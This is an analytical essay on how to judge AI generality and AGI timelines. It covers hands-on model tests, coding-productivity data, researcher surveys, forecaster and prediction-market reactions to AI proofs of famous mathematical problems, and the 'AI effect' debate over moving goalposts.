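*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, November 9, 2026) reached a more favorable verdict. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who had used Fable 5.2 before its public release, defines AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. He points out that this excludes physical work, dealing with people, and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. By this definition, he considers the model "almost" AGI, or a jagged AGI.

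He based this on a deliberately varied set of assignments. In one, he asked Fable to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console, a task for which he knew of no public instructions. The model read the code of the apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to use its lights, knob and joystick, and wrote six playable games on the first try. This is better evidence of generality than a record on a familiar test, because Anthropic is unlikely to have trained the model for that keyboard.

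Mollick also told Fable to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had submitted the plan. But he stopped before any customers signed up, partly because the systems the business would need were not in place. The experiment therefore tested planning a business much more than running one.

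The gaps were clearest when Mollick asked Fable to recreate a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The finished website covers 35 major works, and he found no major errors. However, the first version was "accurate and joyless," and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable also gave confident interpretations of the poems' rhythm and wording without checking what Auden had said. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it but hadn't identified any of them itself. Mollick admits he can't always tell whether such a failure comes from a weakness in the model, a difference in taste or his own unclear instructions.

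Mollick and Epoch AI observed similar strengths and weaknesses. Their verdicts differ largely because Mollick could ask for revisions and judged how close the model came to an expert, while Epoch AI allowed one attempt and judged whether the result was usable. Mollick's standard is more useful to someone who wants a capable assistant. Epoch AI's standard is a better guide to whether a system could replace an employee, because a system that works alone has to detect flaws in its own drafts.

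### More code, but few more releases

Companies already use AI heavily for programming, so its effects should be easier to see there than elsewhere. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads didn't rise to match.

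A simple model shows how such a large gain could produce such a small one. Suppose coding makes up 36 percent of the work on a release, AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. The time per release falls to

0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 ≈ 0.77

of what it was, so the same team can produce 30 percent more releases. Even if coding took no time at all, the increase would be only 56 percent, because people would still have to decide what to build, review the code and deal with users.

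We would expect this from a system that is excellent at one part of a job. But the same numbers could come from a more general system that companies used only for coding, or from developers writing code that no release needed. The study is therefore good evidence that more code does not bring a matching increase in finished products, but weaker evidence about what the models could do if given the rest of the work.

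### How use can mislead

New technologies often take decades to affect the economy, even when they work. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that the gains from electricity took 40 years to appear, and that those from computers did not show up in productivity statistics until the mid-1990s. Companies have to reorganize around a new tool, and laws may require a licensed person to approve work that a machine could do alone. Some of the most capable models are also unavailable to the public, including the one that produced OpenAI's October mathematics results.

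Economic statistics will be a poor test of generality for some time. Suppose a general system has an 80 percent chance of leaving little trace in productivity statistics after two years, and a less general one has a 95 percent chance. Seeing little effect would then favor the less general system by only 1.2 to 1. After 20 years the chances might be 10 percent and 80 percent, and the ratio would be 8 to 1. Slow adoption can't explain failures on the Remote Labor Index or at Epoch AI, because the testers gave the work directly to the models. But an agent might still have failed because it lacked software or background information that a professional would have used.

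Popularity is equally ambiguous evidence of generality. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI reached almost 53 percent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. This shows that many people have tried it, but a technology can be popular without being general, as the pocket calculator was.

Help from people creates the opposite error by making a model look more capable than it is. A user who chooses a suitable task, rejects the first draft and corrects the last one supplies some of the judgment that the model lacks, perhaps without noticing. Mollick's feedback on the poetry course is an example, although he described it openly. A company could measure this contribution by giving the same assignments to a model alone, to employees alone, and to employees working with the model. If the model finished 20 percent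 of the assignments by itself, employees finished 60 percent, and the two together finished 90 percent, the model would clearly be useful, but the 90 percent figure would greatly overstate how much it could do alone.

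## How experts and forecasters revise their views after a milestone

Forecasters react to the same milestones as everyone else. Many people treat a sudden change in AGI forecasts as a further sign that AGI is close, but if they have already counted the milestone that prompted the change, they are counting much of the same evidence twice.

### What a forecast can show

Forecasts made before a milestone show how surprising it was to informed people. This is useful because people who know an outcome tend to remember having expected it. Crowds of forecasters also have a fairly good record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some very important areas.

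However, a surprising event need not be an important one. Suppose forecasters give AGI by 2035 a probability of 20 percent, and a certain proof this month a probability of 1 percent. Here are two sets of beliefs that fit both numbers:

| | Chance of the proof if AGI arrives by 2035 | Chance of the proof if it does not | Probability of AGI by 2035, after the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proof has no bearing on AGI | 1% | 1% | 20% |
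| The proof is a strong sign of AGI | 4% | 0.25% | 80% |

The proof is equally surprising in both cases, but it changes the forecast for AGI only in the second. Most forecasts give only the overall 1 percent, but the likelihood ratio depends on the two separate chances. Few forecasters give enough information in advance to calculate it, although Christiano did for the olympiad.

### Surveys of AI researchers

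The research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the answers of 352 researchers to the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports those of 2,778 to the third. Some respondents were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This includes physical work, so it is a higher standard than most definitions of AGI. Other respondents were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation.

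| Survey | 10% chance of every task | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The last two columns are about 70 years or more apart in every survey, which is hard to explain. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they suggest that some respondents may have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, although they were told not to.

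Smaller changes in wording also mattered. In 2023, some researchers named the year by which machines would have a 50 percent chance of doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for particular years, and their answers put that 50 percent point 34 years away.

The dates forecast for single tasks don't fit neatly with the date for all tasks. The 2023 respondents expected AI to do everything better than people by 2047, but didn't expect it to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics until 2050. Both forecasts could be right, because a machine could be better than every mathematician and still fail at a problem that has defeated them all. But the mismatch suggests that nobody derived the general date from the dates for particular tasks.

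With gaps this large, a single date from these surveys means little. A change between two surveys with the same wording is more informative, because the wording should affect both similarly.

### Tasks that came early

In 2016, researchers expected AI to outperform people at translation by 2024, high-school essays by 2026, truck driving by 2027, writing a bestselling book by 2049 and surgery by 2053. The date for translation was roughly right, but language models could write good school essays some years earlier than predicted.

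The biggest forecasting error so far concerns mathematics. The 2023 survey described the task as solving one problem from a list of long-standing open ones "without more input from humans." OpenAI's October 2026 release arguably met this standard 24 years before the forecast date, since most of its results came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof is more famous but doesn't fit the description as well, because Alpöge guided the model.

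The researchers also got the order wrong. They expected a machine to be able to wire a new house by 2040, ten years before it could solve a famous open problem. When they named occupations that would be among the last to be fully automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work. They may still be right about the occupations, which involve more than writing code and proofs, but they seem to have greatly overestimated how long machines would take to succeed at mathematics.

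Any list of long-range forecasts settled so far will contain too many early arrivals, because a task that researchers expected in 2050 can already have come early but can't be late until then. These examples therefore don't show that researchers are always too cautious.

### Forecasts of general AI from AlphaGo to 2026

The 2016 survey began about seven weeks after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. No earlier survey had asked the same questions, so we can't tell whether the match changed researchers' minds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that a different team surveyed some of the same researchers again in late 2019. The researchers now predicted earlier dates for several near-term tasks, but their date for human-level AI had moved from 2062 to 2076. The panel was small and the change was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that AlphaZero or other recent successes had brought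 the date forward. The full survey of 2022 put it at 2060, almost the same as in 2016.

The forecast date then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later, so progress on those tasks explains little of the change. A more likely explanation is that researchers had used a single system that would attempt almost anything they typed, whereas AlphaGo could only play Go. However, the survey didn't collect respondents' reasons, and two widely publicized open letters about the dangers of AI also appeared during that period.

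AGI forecasts did not move earlier after the olympiad gold medals of July 2025. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, recalls that many people expected AGI much sooner after OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared. In the second half of 2025, they pushed their forecasts back to later than they had been before those models came out. If the medals made anyone expect AGI sooner, other news outweighed them. This fits Epoch AI's view that people who followed the field learned little from the medals.

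The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, surveys experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their views on AGI from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks.
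- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Combining the experts' two figures gives about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and the chance doesn't reach 50 percent until the late 2050s.

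The survey closed nine days before OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, so these dates don't reflect the mathematical results that followed. But one of the panel's short-term forecasts had nearly come true before the survey closed. Experts expected the longest 80 percent time horizon on METR's software tasks to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR had already reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

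Another group made better short-term forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who made forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores but underestimated revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them roughly as junior AI professionals who worry that AI could have terrible consequences, so they do not represent experts as a whole.

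This group's accurate benchmark forecasts are a slight reason to trust its date for general AI, since people who expected slow progress would probably have predicted scores that were too low. But a forecaster can predict next year's scores by extending a trend, without knowing how high the scores would have to go before a system was general.

### How surprising the Riemann proof was

Forecasters had moved their expected date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis much earlier, but not nearly early enough. In July 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus put the likely date in the 2040s, according to Mowshowitz. By November, after the Navier-Stokes solution and OpenAI's October release, the date was 2035. Häggström (2026) notes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that Terence Tao had suggested 2050 only a month before the proof.

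If a proof was equally likely to arrive at any time and had a 50 percent chance of arriving within nine years, the chance in any 40-day period was about 0.8 percent. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Claude estimated a lower chance for a 40-day period, 0.05 percent, and called any estimate above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated.

Mowshowitz points out that many Metaculus users don't update their forecasts, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier than 2035. An extreme case is Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which asks when an AI working alone will settle one of the Clay Institute's seven Millennium problems and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median date moved half a year later, from June to December 2035, while AI was rapidly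 improving at mathematics. Only 17 people had made a forecast.

Experts who considered the Millennium problems more carefully were less surprised. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving one, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. The forecast on another Metaculus question, isinlor's *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI* (2020), was 38 percent in November 2025, ten months before OpenAI released its Navier-Stokes solution.

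Williams reports that after that, superforecasters on the LEAP panel gave a 10 percent chance that another of the remaining Millennium problems, which included the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of 2026. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewer remarks that one solved problem out of seven is little evidence to base a forecast on. Before the Navier-Stokes problem was solved, that one solution in 26 years implied a chance of about 1 percent for any three-month period. The superforecasters' estimate was therefore already about ten times higher than history suggested. Events with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten, so the proof is only weak evidence that they had judged badly.

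Some people responded that the problem must have been easier than everyone thought. Häggström calls this "mostly cope," but it is partly correct, because an unexpected success should make us think both that the solver is stronger and that the problem is easier than we had believed. Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, accepted the point and replied that finding far more efficient AI algorithms might also be easier than expected.

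Soares has a good argument. People thought the Riemann hypothesis was hard because mathematicians had failed to prove it for more than 160 years. Researchers have spent far less time looking for better AI algorithms, so we have less reason to be confident that those are hard to find. But this supports only a wider range of forecasts for AI research, not the conclusion that the algorithms are easy to find.

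### The market on P versus NP

The most dramatic reaction concerned another famous problem, P versus NP, which is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Traders on a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price is roughly a probability. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie as observing that the price for P versus NP being resolved before 2028 had risen from 5 percent to over 50 percent in about a week.

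Raising a forecast from 5 percent to 50 percent requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19. For example, the Riemann proof might have had a 30 percent chance of appearing when it did if P versus NP was going to be resolved before 2028, and a 1.6 percent chance if it was not. This is conceivable because an AI about to settle P versus NP would probably already be strong enough to settle other famous problems.

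Still, the two problems differ in ways that should have made traders more careful. OpenAI had proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis six weeks before the full proof, but computer scientists have proved that several broad families of techniques cannot resolve P versus NP. To justify a price above 50 percent, traders would need a comparable step toward resolving P versus NP, or good reason to think that AI no longer needs one.

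The prices also didn't fit together well. The market gave a 16 percent chance that someone would resolve the problem and have the answer verified within the remaining 37 days of 2026. If that rate continued, the chance by the end of 2027 would be

1 − 0.84^(402/37) ≈ 85%

because 402 days remained until then. Starting instead from 50 percent by the end of 2027, the same calculation gives only about 6 percent for the first 37 days. Both prices could be right if traders suspected that a company already had an unannounced proof. Otherwise, at least one of them was wrong.

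Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction and thought 16 percent was too high for 2026. He had no strong opinion about the new price for 2028, but thought the old price of 5 percent had been too low. If it should have been 15 percent, the Riemann proof would need a likelihood ratio of only 5.7 to justify 50 percent. The price probably should have risen, but part of the jump corrected the earlier mispricing. The contract concerned one more mathematical problem, so we could not infer how much closer AGI had come even from a reasonable price.

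### The AI effect and moving goalposts

Other people respond to a milestone by deciding that the task never required much intelligence, a reaction known as the AI effect. In *Machines Who Think*, her 1979 history of AI, Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics said that it wasn't thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as "whatever machines haven't done yet."

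Many AI researchers accuse critics of moving the goalposts by replacing every test that a machine passes. Papert had made a similar complaint about Dreyfus.

The critics can fairly reply that dropping a refuted criterion is learning. Deep Blue won at chess without general intelligence, so Hofstadter was right to stop treating chess as proof of it.

When experts adopt a new criterion after a milestone, they may have learned something or may be evading the result. To tell which, we can ask whether anyone stated the criterion before the result, and why they chose it. Go passes this test as a successor to chess, because I. J. Good had explained in 1965, decades before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, why Go would be harder to program.

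AlphaGo's victory led to a less clear-cut case. Two weeks after the match, Grace (2016) asked readers in *Concrete AI tasks bleg* to suggest tasks for the AI Impacts survey, and remarked that beating a top Go player would have been a good example until recently. The survey's designers instead asked when a machine would beat the best players after training on only as many games as those players had played. They estimated that AlphaGo had played a hundred million games against itself and Lee about 50,000 in his life, a ratio of 2,000 to 1. They wrote this version after the result, but anyone could check their reason for it, and learning from few examples matters for many tasks besides Go.

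If an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, that alone would be a weak reason to conclude that the problem had been easy, because the same could be said of any problem AI solved. The conclusion would be more convincing from someone who had said beforehand that the problem was overrated, or who could identify a feature of the proof that suited machines and that other hard problems lack.

People had also named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign in advance. Häggström quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who said in 2024 that an AI able to prove it "is not one I'd want to meet." Anyone who agreed at the time can still decide the proof is less alarming than they expected, but they should be able to say what was wrong with their earlier reasoning.

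Even a critic who has good reasons for each new criterion should become less confident after enough failures. Suppose someone has named four tasks as impossible without general intelligence, and narrow systems have since done all four. A simple formula for estimating a chance from a track record, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of attempts:

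(0 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 1/6

Unless the critic has a better argument for the fifth task than for the first four, we should give the fifth task only about a 17 percent chance of requiring general intelligence. A machine doing that task would then be weaker evidence of generality than the critic claimed, and the fact that no machine has done it yet is also a weaker reason to think that general AI is far away.

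Enthusiasts can move goalposts too, by lowering the standard for AGI until an existing system meets it. Forrester's announcement that AGI had arrived relied on an unusually loose definition. If a company adopts an easier definition just after its model has met it, and can't explain what was wrong with the old one, its claim to have reached AGI rests more on the new definition than on new evidence.
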